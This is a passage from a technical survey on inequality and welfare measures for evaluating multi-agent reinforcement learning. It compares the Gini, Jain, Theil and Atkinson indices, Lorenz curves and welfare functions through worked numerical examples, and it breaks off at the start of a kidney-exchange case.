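Three differences between environments make raw E scores hard to compare. The number of agents, N, determines the minimum possible E, which is 1/N, and also changes the competition for resources. Built-in advantages such as skill or a good starting position can lower E before the agents make any choices. Scarcity increases the effect of luck. The corrected Gini removes the minimum's dependence on N but leaves the other problems.

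A score is easier to interpret when compared with the luck baseline and the range of scores possible on that map. The highest possible score is sometimes below 1. If four agents share ten apples, for example, the most equal split is (3, 3, 2, 2), which has an E of 0.9.

The lowest score can depend on behaviour as well as on the map. In Borah's game, suppose each peasant takes x dollars in the first round and the king takes everything else. The king earns 40 − x/3 × 3 = 40 − x points and each peasant earns x/3, so the total is 40 and

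E = 0.25 + x/40.

E is 0.25 if the peasants take nothing, 0.55 if they take $12 each, and 1 if they take the maximum of $30 each. The king is equally greedy in all three cases, so a researcher comparing kings should also compare how much the peasants left for each king to take.

Researchers could estimate the range of scores for maps such as those in Harvest, where nobody can calculate it exactly. Training one agent with the beam and eleven without it, as Perolat and colleagues did, would give a low score for each map, and training agents to share would give a high one. They would need to compare scores at similar total returns, because a group can be equal while producing very little, as under full redistribution in the AI Economist.

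In Zeng and Rudzicz's results, the difference in the private channel's effect between games depends on the scale used. The channel lowered E by 0.146 in Liar's Bar and by 0.267 in Cleanup, so its effect seems nearly twice as large in Cleanup. But Liar's Bar was already less equal without the channel. In either game, E would be 0.5 if two allies took all the reward and split it evenly, and the channel moved E 61% of the way from its starting value to 0.5 in both.

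Despite this match, the channel's effect per game may have differed, because the channel was available for about 60% of the games in Liar's Bar and 75% in Cleanup. The secret advice moved E 20% of the way to 0.5 in Liar's Bar and 35% of the way in Cleanup, although the advice was available for a smaller share of the games in Cleanup.

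## Other inequality indices and where they disagree with the Gini

Suppose the four agents in one simulation have returns (1, 5, 5, 5) and the four in another have (3, 3, 3, 7). Each group earns 16 points in total. One agent is far behind the rest in the first group, and one is far ahead in the second. The Gini coefficient is 0.1875 for both, because in each group three pairs of agents differ by 4 points and the other three pairs are equal.

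Someone who worries about agents being left with almost nothing would probably call (1, 5, 5, 5) the worse result, and some inequality indices also rate it as more unequal. Schwartz and Winship observed that sociologists usually analyze their data with a single index, such as the Gini coefficient or the coefficient of variation. The choice of index can determine which of two groups appears more equal.

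### Five other indices

The coefficient of variation, or CV, is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Both lists have a variance of 3 and a mean of 4, so the CV is 1.73/4 = 0.433. *Measuring inequality in society-oriented Lotka–Volterra-type kinetic equations* relates it to the Gini coefficient. The Gini uses the average gap between agents, while the CV uses the average squared gap:

CV² = (average squared gap) / (2 × mean²).

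Squaring gives one large gap more weight than several small ones that add up to the same amount.

Jain's index comes from computer networking, where many users share a connection. Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination*, wanted a score between 0 and 1 that worked for any number of users, didn't depend on the units, and responded to every change in the allocation. They proposed

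J = (Σᵢ Rᵢ)² / (N Σᵢ Rᵢ²).

For both lists, this is 256/(4 × 76) = 0.842. If k of N users share everything equally and the rest get nothing, J is k/N. Giving $2 each to 10 people out of 100 therefore scores 0.1. The equality metric E is also k/N in such cases, but the two scores differ for less extreme lists. For example, E is 0.75 for both (0, 33.3, 33.3, 33.3) and (10, 20, 30, 40), while J is 0.75 for the first and 0.833 for the second.

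Theil's index compares each return with the mean, μ, using a logarithm:

T = (1/N) Σᵢ (Rᵢ/μ) ln(Rᵢ/μ).

An agent with a return of zero contributes zero to the sum. T is 0 when all returns are equal and ln N when one agent has everything.

Atkinson's index has a parameter, ε, which sets how much weight the lowest returns get:

A = 1 − [(1/N) Σᵢ (Rᵢ/μ)^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)).

At ε = 1 this formula is undefined, but its limit is one minus the geometric mean divided by the arithmetic mean. For (1, 5, 5, 5), the geometric mean is 3.34, so A is 1 − 3.34/4 = 0.164. Under the welfare function behind the index, the group could give up 16.4% of its total and be just as well off if it shared the rest equally.

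The minimum-to-maximum ratio is the lowest return divided by the highest. Jain and colleagues rejected it because it ignores everyone in between.

| Index | (1, 5, 5, 5) | (3, 3, 3, 7) | Perfect equality | One of four agents has everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.75 |
| CV | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0 | 1.73 |
| Jain | 0.842 | 0.842 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Theil | 0.123 | 0.083 | 0 | 1.39 |
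| Atkinson, ε = 1 | 0.164 | 0.073 | 0 | 1 |
| Minimum/maximum | 0.2 | 0.429 | 1 | 0 |

The returns (1, 5, 5, 5) are less equal than (3, 3, 3, 7) by the Theil index, the Atkinson index and the minimum-to-maximum ratio. The gap between the two Atkinson values widens as the index's inequality-aversion parameter, ε, rises. With ε = 2, the Atkinson index is 0.375 for (1, 5, 5, 5) and 0.125 for (3, 3, 3, 7).

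The last two columns matter because raw values of different indices aren't comparable. Mendez and Kampik (2026), in *The AR Fairness Metamodel*, subtract both Gini and Theil from 1 to get fairness scores for the list (5, 10, 15, 20, 50, 100). They get 0.5 and 0.568, and conclude that the list is somewhat fairer by Theil's index than by the Gini. But Theil's maximum for six agents is ln 6, or 1.79, so the Theil score can fall to −0.79, while the Gini score can't fall below 0.17. The difference between 0.5 and 0.568 is therefore weak evidence that the indices disagree.

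### Jain's index and the CV contain the same information

Dividing the top and bottom of Jain's formula by N² turns it into the squared mean divided by the average squared return. The average squared return equals the squared mean plus the variance, so

J = μ² / (μ² + variance) = 1 / (1 + CV²).

In the example, CV² is 0.1875 and J is 1/1.1875 = 0.842. (CV² equals the Gini coefficient here only by coincidence.) For non-negative returns, anyone who knows CV² or J can calculate the other, and the two always rank lists the same way, so reporting both for the same list adds nothing.

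The same index has appeared under other names. *Beware the Gini Index! A New Inequality Measure* proposes the variance divided by the average squared return, which equals 1 − J. It also interprets J multiplied by N as the effective number of agents sharing the reward equally, which is 3.37 for both lists.

Jain and colleagues also interpret J as the average ratio of each user's allocation to a "fair allocation mark", which is the sum of squared allocations divided by the total. The mark is 76/16 = 4.75 in both lists, above the mean of 4. Giving one agent slightly more raises J if that agent is below the mark and lowers J if it is above. An agent with 4.5 points would therefore count as disadvantaged even though it earned more than average.

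The minimum-to-maximum ratio also sets a lower bound on J. If the highest return is K times the lowest, J is at least 4K/(K + 1)². For (3, 3, 3, 7), the bound is 0.84, so its J of 0.842 is nearly as low as the ratio allows. (1, 5, 5, 5) has the same J, but its bound is only 0.556. A high ratio therefore guarantees a high J, but J can also be high when the ratio is low.

### Gini and Jain in a simulated fishery

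Gini and Jain can be worth reporting together, unlike Jain and the CV. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (Danassis, Erden and Faltings, 2021) uses both Gini and Jain in a simulated fishery. Agents decide how hard to fish at each step, and overfishing reduces the stock for everyone. In some runs, the agents also see an arbitrary signal that cycles like the days of the week and can help them take turns.

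The table shows averages over eight runs with 64 agents and a fast-growing stock. At a stock level of 1, the fishery is on the edge of surviving even if everyone always fishes at full effort.

| Stock level | Signal | Total return | Jain | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | no | 1,320 | 0.9752 | 0.0779 |
| 0.9 | yes | 7,172 | 0.9991 | 0.0167 |
| 1.0 | no | 2,490 | 0.9986 | 0.0061 |
| 1.0 | yes | 16,849 | 0.9989 | 0.0186 |

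At a stock level of 0.9, both indices show more equality with the signal. Jain rose by 2.4% and Gini fell by 78.6%. The percentages differ so much mostly because Jain measures equality and Gini measures inequality. One minus Jain, which measures inequality, fell by 96%, and one minus Gini, which measures equality, rose by 6.6%.

At a stock level of 1.0, the indices disagree. With the signal, the Gini coefficient tripled, while Jain's index barely changed and moved slightly towards equality. This is probably because the signal changed how the gaps between agents' returns were distributed. Without the signal, an average of 63.9 of the 64 agents fished at two-thirds of full effort or more. If nearly all of them earned the same and a rare outlier earned much less or more, the average gap, which the Gini uses, would be tiny, but the squaring in Jain's index would give the outlier a lot of weight.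 With the signal, the two scores are related about as they would be if returns followed a bell curve, which suggests many small differences. All these groups were very equal, so the disagreement wouldn't matter much in practice, but the indices can disagree in the same way about less equal groups.

### What one transferred point is worth

The indices differ in how much they change when a small amount of return moves from a richer agent to a poorer one. The change in the Gini depends on how many ranks apart the two agents are. The change in the CV depends on the difference between their returns, the change in Theil on the ratio of their returns, and the change in Atkinson with ε = 1 on the difference between 1/(poorer return) and 1/(richer return).

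In the list (10, 20, 30, 40), neighbouring agents are one rank and 10 points apart. The table compares the effects of small, equal transfers between neighbours, scaled so that the transfer between the top two has an effect of 1.

| Index | From 20 to 10 | From 30 to 20 | From 40 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CV | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Theil | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Atkinson, ε = 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

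Theil and Atkinson therefore change most when the poorest agent gains, which is why they are higher for (1, 5, 5, 5) than for (3, 3, 3, 7). The Gini and the CV are the same for both lists because the lists are mirror images. Subtracting each return in (1, 5, 5, 5) from 8 gives (7, 3, 3, 3), which has the same mean and the same gaps between returns. Any index calculated only from the mean and the sizes of the gaps is the same for both lists.

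The Gini and the CV differ when a few agents are far ahead. If the top agent in the example had 940 points instead of 40, it would still rank one place above the agent with 30. A very small transfer from the top agent to that agent would therefore lower the Gini by as much as the same transfer from the agent with 20 to the agent with 10, but it would lower the CV about 91 times as much.

*Beware the Gini Index!* argues that the Gini is misleading for populations with extreme winners. An exponential distribution and a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5 both have a Gini of 0.5, but very high returns are rare in the exponential distribution and common enough in the Pareto one to make its variance infinite. Jain's index is 0.5 for the exponential distribution but falls towards zero for the Pareto one as the population grows.

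The Gini's weaker response to extremes can also be an advantage. If one agent's return is 940 because of a bug or a single lucky episode, the CV will mostly reflect that one return. In groups of four or twelve agents, the shape of the distribution is hard to identify with much confidence, so it's better to look at the returns themselves than to choose an index by its sensitivity to extremes.

### When all the indices must agree

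The Lorenz curve shows whether the choice of index can affect a ranking. These are the curves for the two lists:

| Poorest fraction of agents | Share in (1, 5, 5, 5) | Share in (3, 3, 3, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 75% | 68.75% | 56.25% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The curve for (1, 5, 5, 5) starts lower, meets the other at the halfway point and then rises above it. The area between the curves is the same on both sides of the crossing, so the Gini coefficients are equal.

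Suppose instead that two groups have the same size and total income, and that one group's Lorenz curve is never below the other's. Anthony Atkinson proved in 1970 that the group with the higher curve is then at least as well off under every welfare function that adds up the same concave function of each person's income. (Concave means that each extra unit adds no more than the one before.) In 1973, Partha Dasgupta, Amartya Sen and David Starrett extended the result to a much wider class of welfare functions, including some that aren't sums. The result also implies that every anonymous inequality index that satisfies the transfer principle shows no more inequality in the group with the higher curve than in the other.

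If two groups have the same size and total return, and one group's Lorenz curve lies above the other's, a series of transfers from richer to poorer agents can turn the lower curve into the higher one. An index that never rises under such transfers therefore cannot rate the group with the higher curve as more unequal. The result extends to groups with different totals if the index does not depend on scale, and to groups of different sizes if it also stays the same when every agent is duplicated.

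If two Lorenz curves cross, some indices that satisfy the transfer principle will disagree about which distribution is more unequal. For example, no series of equalizing transfers can turn (3, 3, 3, 7) into (1, 5, 5, 5), because the lowest return would have to fall, or do the reverse, because the highest return would have to rise.

Theil and Atkinson rate (1, 5, 5, 5) as less equal than (3, 3, 3, 7), but a variant of Jain's index does the opposite. Jain and colleagues considered replacing the squares in their formula with other powers. With cubes, the index is the cubed mean divided by the average cubed return, which is 0.681 for (1, 5, 5, 5) and 0.604 for (3, 3, 3, 7), so the group with one privileged agent is less equal. They chose squares because the scores are easier to interpret. When 10% of users share everything, the index is 0.1 with squares but 0.01 with cubes.

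It makes sense to plot the Lorenz curves before comparing indices. If one curve is higher throughout, the standard indices will all rank the distributions the same way, though some may show ties. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on whether the researcher cares more about the bottom or the top of the distribution.

A designer can also use Lorenz curves to choose between allocations. *Fair welfare maximization* (Goel, Meyerson and Weber, 2008) proposes an index called the fairness ratio, which doesn't depend on a particular welfare function. Maximizing it gives an allocation that no other feasible allocation beats on the Lorenz comparison. This allocation is also Pareto-optimal, meaning nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

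### Inequality within and between groups

Agents in a simulation often have different roles, such as cleaners and harvesters in Cleanup. Theil's index makes it possible to calculate how much inequality lies between roles and how much lies within them. If group g has a fraction p of the agents and a fraction s of the total return,

T = Σ s × (Theil within the group) + Σ s × ln(s/p),

where both sums run over the groups. The last sum is the inequality that would remain if every agent earned its group's average.

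Suppose two of the four agents are cleaners, who earn 6 points in total, and two are harvesters, who earn 10. Both example lists fit this description:

| Part of Theil's index | Cleaners (1, 5), harvesters (5, 5) | Cleaners (3, 3), harvesters (3, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Between roles | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Among cleaners | 0.091 | 0 |
| Among harvesters | 0 | 0.051 |
| Total | 0.123 | 0.083 |

Inequality between roles is the same in both lists, so the whole difference between them comes from inequality within a role. In one list a cleaner earned much less than its partner, and in the other a harvester earned much more.

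The between-role component of inequality isn't necessarily caused by the roles. Dividing the returns (1, 5, 5, 5) into two pairs always gives a between-pair component of 0.032, because the pairs are always (1, 5) and (5, 5). In small groups, researchers therefore need to check whether the same role earns less over many episodes and seeds.

*Beware the Gini Index!* notes that the Gini coefficient doesn't decompose in this way. It still can when the groups' returns don't overlap, as in both lists above, where no cleaner earned more than any harvester. There, the part between roles is 0.125 and the part within them is 0.0625, which add up to the full 0.1875. If the cleaners earned (10, 30) and the harvesters (20, 40), the two parts would be 0.1 each, but the Gini of the whole group would be 0.25. The remaining 0.05 arises because one cleaner earned more than one harvester.

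Overlap also explains why (1, 4, 5) and (2, 2, 6), which had equal Gini coefficients in the earlier example, had different ones after an agent with 2 points joined each group. The within-group and between-group parts are the same in both cases, but the new agent overlaps with the original three only in the first, where it earns more than the agent with 1 point.

The squared CV also decomposes exactly, but the weight on each group's squared CV is the group's share of the agents times the square of the ratio of its mean to the overall mean. In both examples, the squared CV is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 is between roles and 0.125 is within them. Theil is usually easier to interpret because its weights are shares of the total return and add up to 1.

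### Minimum Reallocation of Excess

Like the Gini coefficient, the other indices are anonymous, so none of them shows which agents are worse off. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Scalar Welfare* that such indices can therefore hide unequal treatment, and that an index may give similar scores to a group with many mild deviations from the mean and a group with a few severe ones. They propose a measure called Minimum Reallocation of Excess (MRE) and train agents under a limit on it.

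MRE starts from a tolerance band around the mean. With a tolerance τ of 0.1, any return within 10% of the mean counts as equal enough. An agent outside the band has an excess, which is its distance from the nearer edge:

eᵢ = max(|Rᵢ − μ| − τμ, 0).

The measure is half the sum of the differences between each agent's excess and the average excess, ē:

H = ½ Σᵢ |eᵢ − ē|.

Nguyen and colleagues also use a normalized version, H/N. For (1, 5, 5, 5), the band runs from 3.6 to 4.4. The excesses are 2.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and their average is 1.1, so H is 1.5 and H/N is 0.375.

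H is anonymous, because rearranging the returns doesn't change it. Nguyen and colleagues report who is affected in separate lists beside H. One shows which agents are outside the band, and another shows each agent's share of the total excess. In the example, all four agents are outside the band, and the agent with 1 point has 59% of the excess. These lists are useful, especially over many episodes, but they could accompany a Gini coefficient just as well.

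H also doesn't depend on whether an agent is above or below the band. The list (3, 3, 3, 7) has the same four excesses in a different order, so its H is also 1.5. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest calculating H separately for agents above and below the mean.

The lack of direction causes a more serious problem. Nguyen and colleagues state that H satisfies the transfer principle, but a small example contradicts this. Suppose four agents have (2, 2, 0, 0), and an agent with 2 points gives 1 point to an agent with none. The new distribution, (2, 1, 1, 0), is more equal because its Lorenz curve is never lower than before, and the Gini falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

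| Returns | Excess with τ = 0.1 | Average excess | H | H/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 1, 1, 0) | (0.9, 0, 0, 0.9) | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.225 |

H rises from 0, its best possible value, to 0.9. This contradicts Nguyen and colleagues' claim that a more equal list with the same total never has a higher H. They make an exception for lists in which the excess is already uniform, but only to their other claim, that a transfer strictly lowers H.

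H falls when the excess becomes more evenly spread. Moving reward from a rich agent to a poor one isn't the same as moving excess between them, because both may have an excess of 0.9, one for having too much and the other for having too little. A system designed only to minimize H could therefore settle on an outcome in which half the agents receive all the reward.

For the same reason, H doesn't measure how much reward must move to bring every agent inside the band, although Nguyen and colleagues describe it that way. In (2, 2, 0, 0), the band runs from 0.9 to 1.1, so each agent with 2 points must give up 0.9. A total of 1.8 points must move, but H is 0. In general, the amount that must move is the total excess above the band or the total shortfall below it, whichever is larger. This amount is 2.6 for both (1, 5, 5, 5) and (3, 3, 3, 7).

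The suggested split into agents above and below the mean would fix the four-agent example. Calculating H separately for the two sides and adding the results gives 1.8 before the transfer and 1.35 after it. Reporting the two sides separately would also distinguish the two original lists. For (1, 5, 5, 5), H is 0.45 above the mean and 1.95 below it, and for (3, 3, 3, 7) the two values are reversed.

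### Choosing an index

The right index depends on what the researcher wants to know:

| Question | Suitable measure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the typical gap between two agents? | Gini, or E | Same score for one deprived or one privileged agent |
| Are a few agents far from the rest? | CV or Jain, but not both | One extreme return can dominate |
| How badly off are the lowest earners? | Atkinson | Depends on ε |
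| How far apart are the two extremes? | Minimum/maximum | Ignores everyone else |
| How much inequality lies between roles? | Theil, split by role | A difference between roles may be due to chance |
| Could another index reverse the ranking? | Lorenz curves | No ranking if they cross |
| How much reward must move to bring everyone near the mean? | The larger of the total excess and total shortfall | Depends on the width of the band |
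| Which agents are worse off? | Returns listed by agent or role | No single score |

Zero and negative returns limit the choice further. When ε is 1 or more, a single zero return puts Atkinson's index at its maximum of 1, however the other agents share the reward, so the index can't distinguish between Harvest groups in which at least one agent eats nothing. A value of ε below 1 avoids this. Theil and Atkinson generally don't work with negative returns, and the CV has the same problem as the Gini when the total is near zero.

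Jain's index J gives a number between 0 and 1 unless every return is zero, but Jain and colleagues intended it only for non-negative allocations. J is 0 for both (−15, −5, 5, 15) and (−1, 0, 0, 1) because the gains and losses in each cancel out.

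## Combining equality with total return

An equality score can be high even when a group earns almost nothing, as in some of the collapsed games in Borah's study. This isn't rare, because behaviour that ruins a group often leaves all its members with similarly low returns.

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with people that measured both total return and inequality. Groups of four played for up to 40 rounds with a pool that started at 200 units. Each round, an allocation rule gave the players units from the pool, and each player chose how many to keep and how many to send back. The units they sent back grew by 40%, but the pool could never hold more than 200. The surplus was the total the players kept, and the Gini coefficient measured how unequally they shared it.

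Forty groups played under each of four rules. The equal rule divided the pool evenly, regardless of what the players had sent back. The proportional rule gave each player a share proportional to what they had returned in the previous round, so a player who returned nothing received nothing from then on. The mixed rule averaged the equal and proportional rules. The fourth rule was a neural network that Koster and colleagues trained on simulated players to maximize the total surplus.

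| Rule | Surplus | Gini | Lasted 40 rounds with anyone active | With all four active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | lowest | about 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | low | about 0.1 | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | higher | just under 0.4 | 60% | 0% |
| Trained network | highest | just over 0.2 | 65% | about 36% |

Under the equal rule, 95% of the games collapsed, yet the Gini coefficient was about as low as in any condition. Koster and colleagues explain that the coefficient is lowest after a collapse "because nobody gets anything". Someone choosing a rule by E alone would prefer the equal rule to the trained network, although the network's surplus was about 150% greater than even the proportional rule's.

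### Equality in the prisoner's dilemma

Pairs of language models can also have equal returns either because both cooperate or because both defect. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran 12,000 pairs through a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with each of six models playing against a copy of itself. The prompt stated the payoffs as penalties of 2 each if both players cooperate and 6 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets 10. Han and colleagues multiplied all the penalties by one of ten constants between 0.01 and 1,000, which shouldn't affect a player that cares only about minimizing its penalty.

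To measure equality, they converted the penalties to scores between 0 and 1, where 1 means no penalty and 0 means the largest penalty. Two cooperators then each score 0.8 per round, two defectors each score 0.4, and a defector who exploits a cooperator scores 1 while the cooperator scores 0. The conversion avoids the problems that negative returns cause for E.

The gap between two players in this game follows directly from their moves. If both choose the same action in a round, they score the same. If player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates, player 1 gains a lead of 1, and if the roles are reversed, player 1 falls behind by 1. Let p be the fraction of rounds in which player 1 exploits player 2, and q the fraction in which player 2 exploits player 1. The final gap, averaged over the rounds, is

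gap = |p − q| = (p + q) − 2 min(p, q).

The second form is the total exploitation minus the part that cancels out. If player 1 exploits player 2 in three of the ten rounds and player 2 exploits player 1 in one, the gap is 0.2 per round. With other payoffs, the gap is the same expression times the difference between the exploiter's payoff and the victim's.

The identity held exactly for all 12,000 pairs, and 31.9% of them had no gap. The gap's correlation with total exploitation was 0.90. It wasn't perfect because some players exploited each other and the effects cancelled. Han and colleagues plotted equality against each pair's combined score and got a V shape. Equality was high among pairs that mostly defected, lower among pairs with a lot of exploitation, and high again among pairs that mostly cooperated.

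They conclude that inequality within a pair measures a failure to coordinate rather than a preference about how to share. The identity doesn't fully support that conclusion, since a player that dislikes unequal outcomes could keep the gap small by copying its partner's moves. The identity does show that a small gap is weak evidence of a dislike of unequal outcomes, because two players that always defect also have no gap.

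The identity also applies only to the gap, while the Gini coefficient G depends on the total as well. Suppose one player exploits the other in one of ten rounds, and they either both cooperate or both defect in the other nine. The gap is 0.1 per round either way, but G is 0.03 if they cooperate in those nine and 0.06 if they defect.

The equality measures also did not reflect changes in behaviour. Han and colleagues found no trend in either the gap or the Gini coefficient as the payoffs grew, although average cooperation across the six models varied by 12.5 percentage points between payoff scales. For one model, Grok 4.20, cooperation ranged from 27% to 91%.

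### Multiplying the total by E

The usual repair is to multiply the total return by E. These are the results for four ways of playing ten rounds with Han and colleagues' converted scores:

| Behaviour | Returns | Total | E | Total × E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | (8, 8) | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| Players take turns exploiting each other | (5, 5) | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Both always defect | (4, 4) | 8 | 1 | 8 |
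| One always exploits the other | (10, 0) | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |

E is the same for the first three, and the total return is the same for taking turns as for constant exploitation. The product of E and the total return differs across all four and is lowest for constant exploitation.

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques and colleagues multiplied total return by 1 − G because some groups had high totals even though one agent had failed to learn. They trained groups of five agents on Harvest, and in some seeds one agent never learned to collect apples. The other four then had less competition, which made sustainable harvesting easier and raised the total return. The main results exclude those seeds, as Hughes and colleagues had done in their own experiments, and the product was an alternative to excluding them. Their method, which rewards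 agents for influencing what others do, performed best on both measures.

They found a similar problem in Cleanup when they rewarded agents for the group's return as well as their own. Totals rose, but in every solution with a total above 20, at least one agent had a return of zero or less.

Multiplying total return by equality (E) reduces the advantage a group can gain from having a failed learner, but doesn't remove it. If one of five agents earns nothing and the other four share equally, E is 0.8, so the group scores higher than a perfectly equal group if its total return is more than 25% higher. With the corrected Gini coefficient, E is 0.75 and the total has to be more than 33% higher. Leaving out the failed seeds removes the advantage, but it also hides how often training fails.

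### What the product rewards

Substituting the definition of G into the product gives

total × E = total − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N).

The product is therefore the total return minus a penalty for the gaps between agents. For (10, 20, 30, 40), it is 100 − 200/8 = 75. Since this formula doesn't divide by the total, it also works when the total is zero or negative. The list (−10, 0, 10, 20) scores 20 − 25 = −5. The list (−15, −5, 5, 15) scores −25, although E is undefined for it because its total is zero.

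The rank formula for G shows how much each agent's return contributes:

total × E = Σᵢ (2N + 1 − 2i) R₍ᵢ₎ / N.

With four agents, the weights from poorest to richest are 1.75, 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25. An extra apple therefore adds seven times as much to the score when the poorest agent eats it as when the richest does. For N agents the ratio is 2N − 1, or 23 in a group of twelve. The weights depend only on rank, not on the size of the gaps between returns.

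With the corrected Gini coefficient, the formula becomes

total × corrected E = Σᵢ 2(N − i) R₍ᵢ₎ / (N − 1).

With the corrected E, the weights for four agents are 2, 1.33, 0.67 and 0, from poorest to richest. The richest agent's weight is zero because any gain for that agent lowers equality enough to cancel the higher total. In a group of two, only the poorer agent's return counts. The total multiplied by the corrected E is twice that return, and the mean multiplied by the corrected E equals it.

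When the mean return is multiplied by E, the choice between the corrected and uncorrected versions of E can change which group scores higher, even if the groups are the same size. This can't happen with E alone. For returns of (4, 20) and (7, 9), the scores are 8 and 7.5 with the uncorrected E, but 4 and 7 with the corrected E, so the correction reverses the ranking.

Economists know the mean multiplied by 1 − G as Sen's welfare function, after Amartya Sen, who used it in a 1976 paper on comparing national incomes. A World Bank handbook, *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, describes it as an inequality-adjusted mean. The mean multiplied by the corrected E is what the poorer of two randomly chosen agents earns on average. In (10, 20, 30, 40), the lower returns in the six pairs are 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 and 30, which average 16.7. The uncorrected version gives 18.75 because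 it allows the same agent to be drawn twice.

A change in this score can come from a larger mean, less inequality or both. *Evaluating the Impact of Regulatory Policies on Social Welfare in Difference-in-Difference Settings* (2023) separates the two effects:

change in mean × E = (change in mean) × (new E) + (old mean) × (change in E).

If the surplus under the proportional rule in Koster and colleagues' experiment is set to 1, the network's surplus is about 2.5, and E rises from about 0.6 to 0.8. The product of surplus and E rises from 0.6 to 2.0, with 1.2 of the increase coming from the larger surplus and 0.2 from greater equality. Zheng and colleagues' learned tax policy in the AI Economist raised the product by increasing equality, even though productivity fell.

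### Other welfare functions

Sen's function belongs to a family that Weymark (1981), in *Generalized gini inequality indices*, studied. A generalized Gini welfare function sorts the returns from lowest to highest and adds them up with weights that never increase:

W = Σᵢ wᵢ R₍ᵢ₎, with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ w_N ≥ 0 and Σᵢ wᵢ = 1.

For four agents, Sen's function has the weights 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, or 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0 with the correction. *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives an equivalent definition that needs no sorting, which is the lowest weighted sum over all ways of assigning the weights to the agents.

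Other choices of weights produce several well-known welfare functions, as Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show:

- Utilitarian welfare gives all agents equal weight, so it is the mean return. For groups of one size, it ranks them in the same order as the total.
- Maximin welfare gives all the weight to the poorest agent.
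- Leximin compares the poorest agents first. If they are tied, it compares the second poorest, and so on. It is the limit of the family as each weight becomes infinitely larger than the next.

Maximin ranks (0, 0, 0, 100) and (0, 40, 50, 60) equally because the lowest return in both is 0. Leximin ranks the second list higher because its second-lowest return is 40.

A different family bases an agent's weight on how much it earned instead of its rank. The α-fair welfare function is

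W = Σᵢ Rᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α), for α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1.

An extra point for an agent with return R is worth R^(−α). When α is 0, every point counts equally and the function is utilitarian. As α grows, the lowest returns count for more, and the ranking approaches leximin. At α = 1, the formula is undefined, and the sum of the logarithms of the returns replaces it. Maximizing that sum also maximizes the product of the returns, which is called Nash welfare.

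The parameter α is the same as ε in Atkinson's inequality index.

*What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) estimated α at 0.48 from a survey of 2,068 UK adults, who judged how important it was to raise someone's wellbeing by one unit from different starting levels. With that value, an extra point for an agent with 10 points is worth 1.9 times as much as one for an agent with 40. The ratio is 4 under Nash welfare and 7 under the product for the list (10, 20, 30, 40). The survey was about people's wellbeing, so it doesn't show what α should be for simulated agents' rewards, but it gives some idea of how strongly each function favours the poor.

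### Three groups ranked

Suppose three groups of four agents have these returns:

- (10, 20, 30, 40), the example used throughout
- (18, 18, 18, 18), which is perfectly equal but has the lowest total
- (0, 40, 50, 60), in which one agent has failed to learn and the others do well

Each welfare score in the table is the return that, if all four agents earned it, would give the same welfare as their actual returns. This puts the welfare functions on a common scale. Leximin has no such score, so the table gives its ranking instead.

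| Measure | (10, 20, 30, 40) | (18, 18, 18, 18) | (0, 40, 50, 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E alone | 0.75 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Utilitarian (mean) | 25 | 18 | 37.5 |
| α-fair, α = 0.48 | 23.7 | 18 | 28.6 |
| Mean × E | 18.8 | 18 | 25.6 |
| Mean × corrected E | 16.7 | 18 | 21.7 |
| Nash (α = 1) | 22.1 | 18 | 0 |
| Maximin | 10 | 18 | 0 |
| Leximin | second | first | third |

Each list of returns ranks first under at least one welfare function. The group with the failed learner has the highest product of total return and equality, with or without the correction. It is the least equal of the three, but its high total outweighs the penalty for inequality. Nash welfare ranks the same group last because a single return of zero makes the product of the returns zero.

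That makes Nash welfare very sensitive near zero. If the failed learner ate a single apple, the group's score would jump from 0 to 18.6, above the perfectly equal group's 18. Setting α below 1 avoids this jump. Raising α above 1 favours the equal group more. At α = 3, the first group's score falls to 16.8, so the equal group comes first, as it does under leximin.

Researchers can check in advance whether such a disagreement is possible by adding up the returns from the poorest agent upwards. The running totals are 10, 30, 60, 100 for the first group, 18, 36, 54, 72 for the second and 0, 40, 90, 150 for the third. Dividing these totals by the number of agents and plotting them gives each group's generalized Lorenz curve. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* notes that Sen's function is twice the area under this curve. If one group's running totals are never lower than another's,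 all the welfare functions in the table rank it at least as high. Here every pair of curves crosses, so the ranking depends on the function.

### A case from kidney exchange

Multiplying total return by E can also leave an agent with nothing even when this is avoidable. Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026), in *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, study patients who each have a willing but incompatible donor. These patients can swap donors, and a lottery chooses among the possible exchanges.

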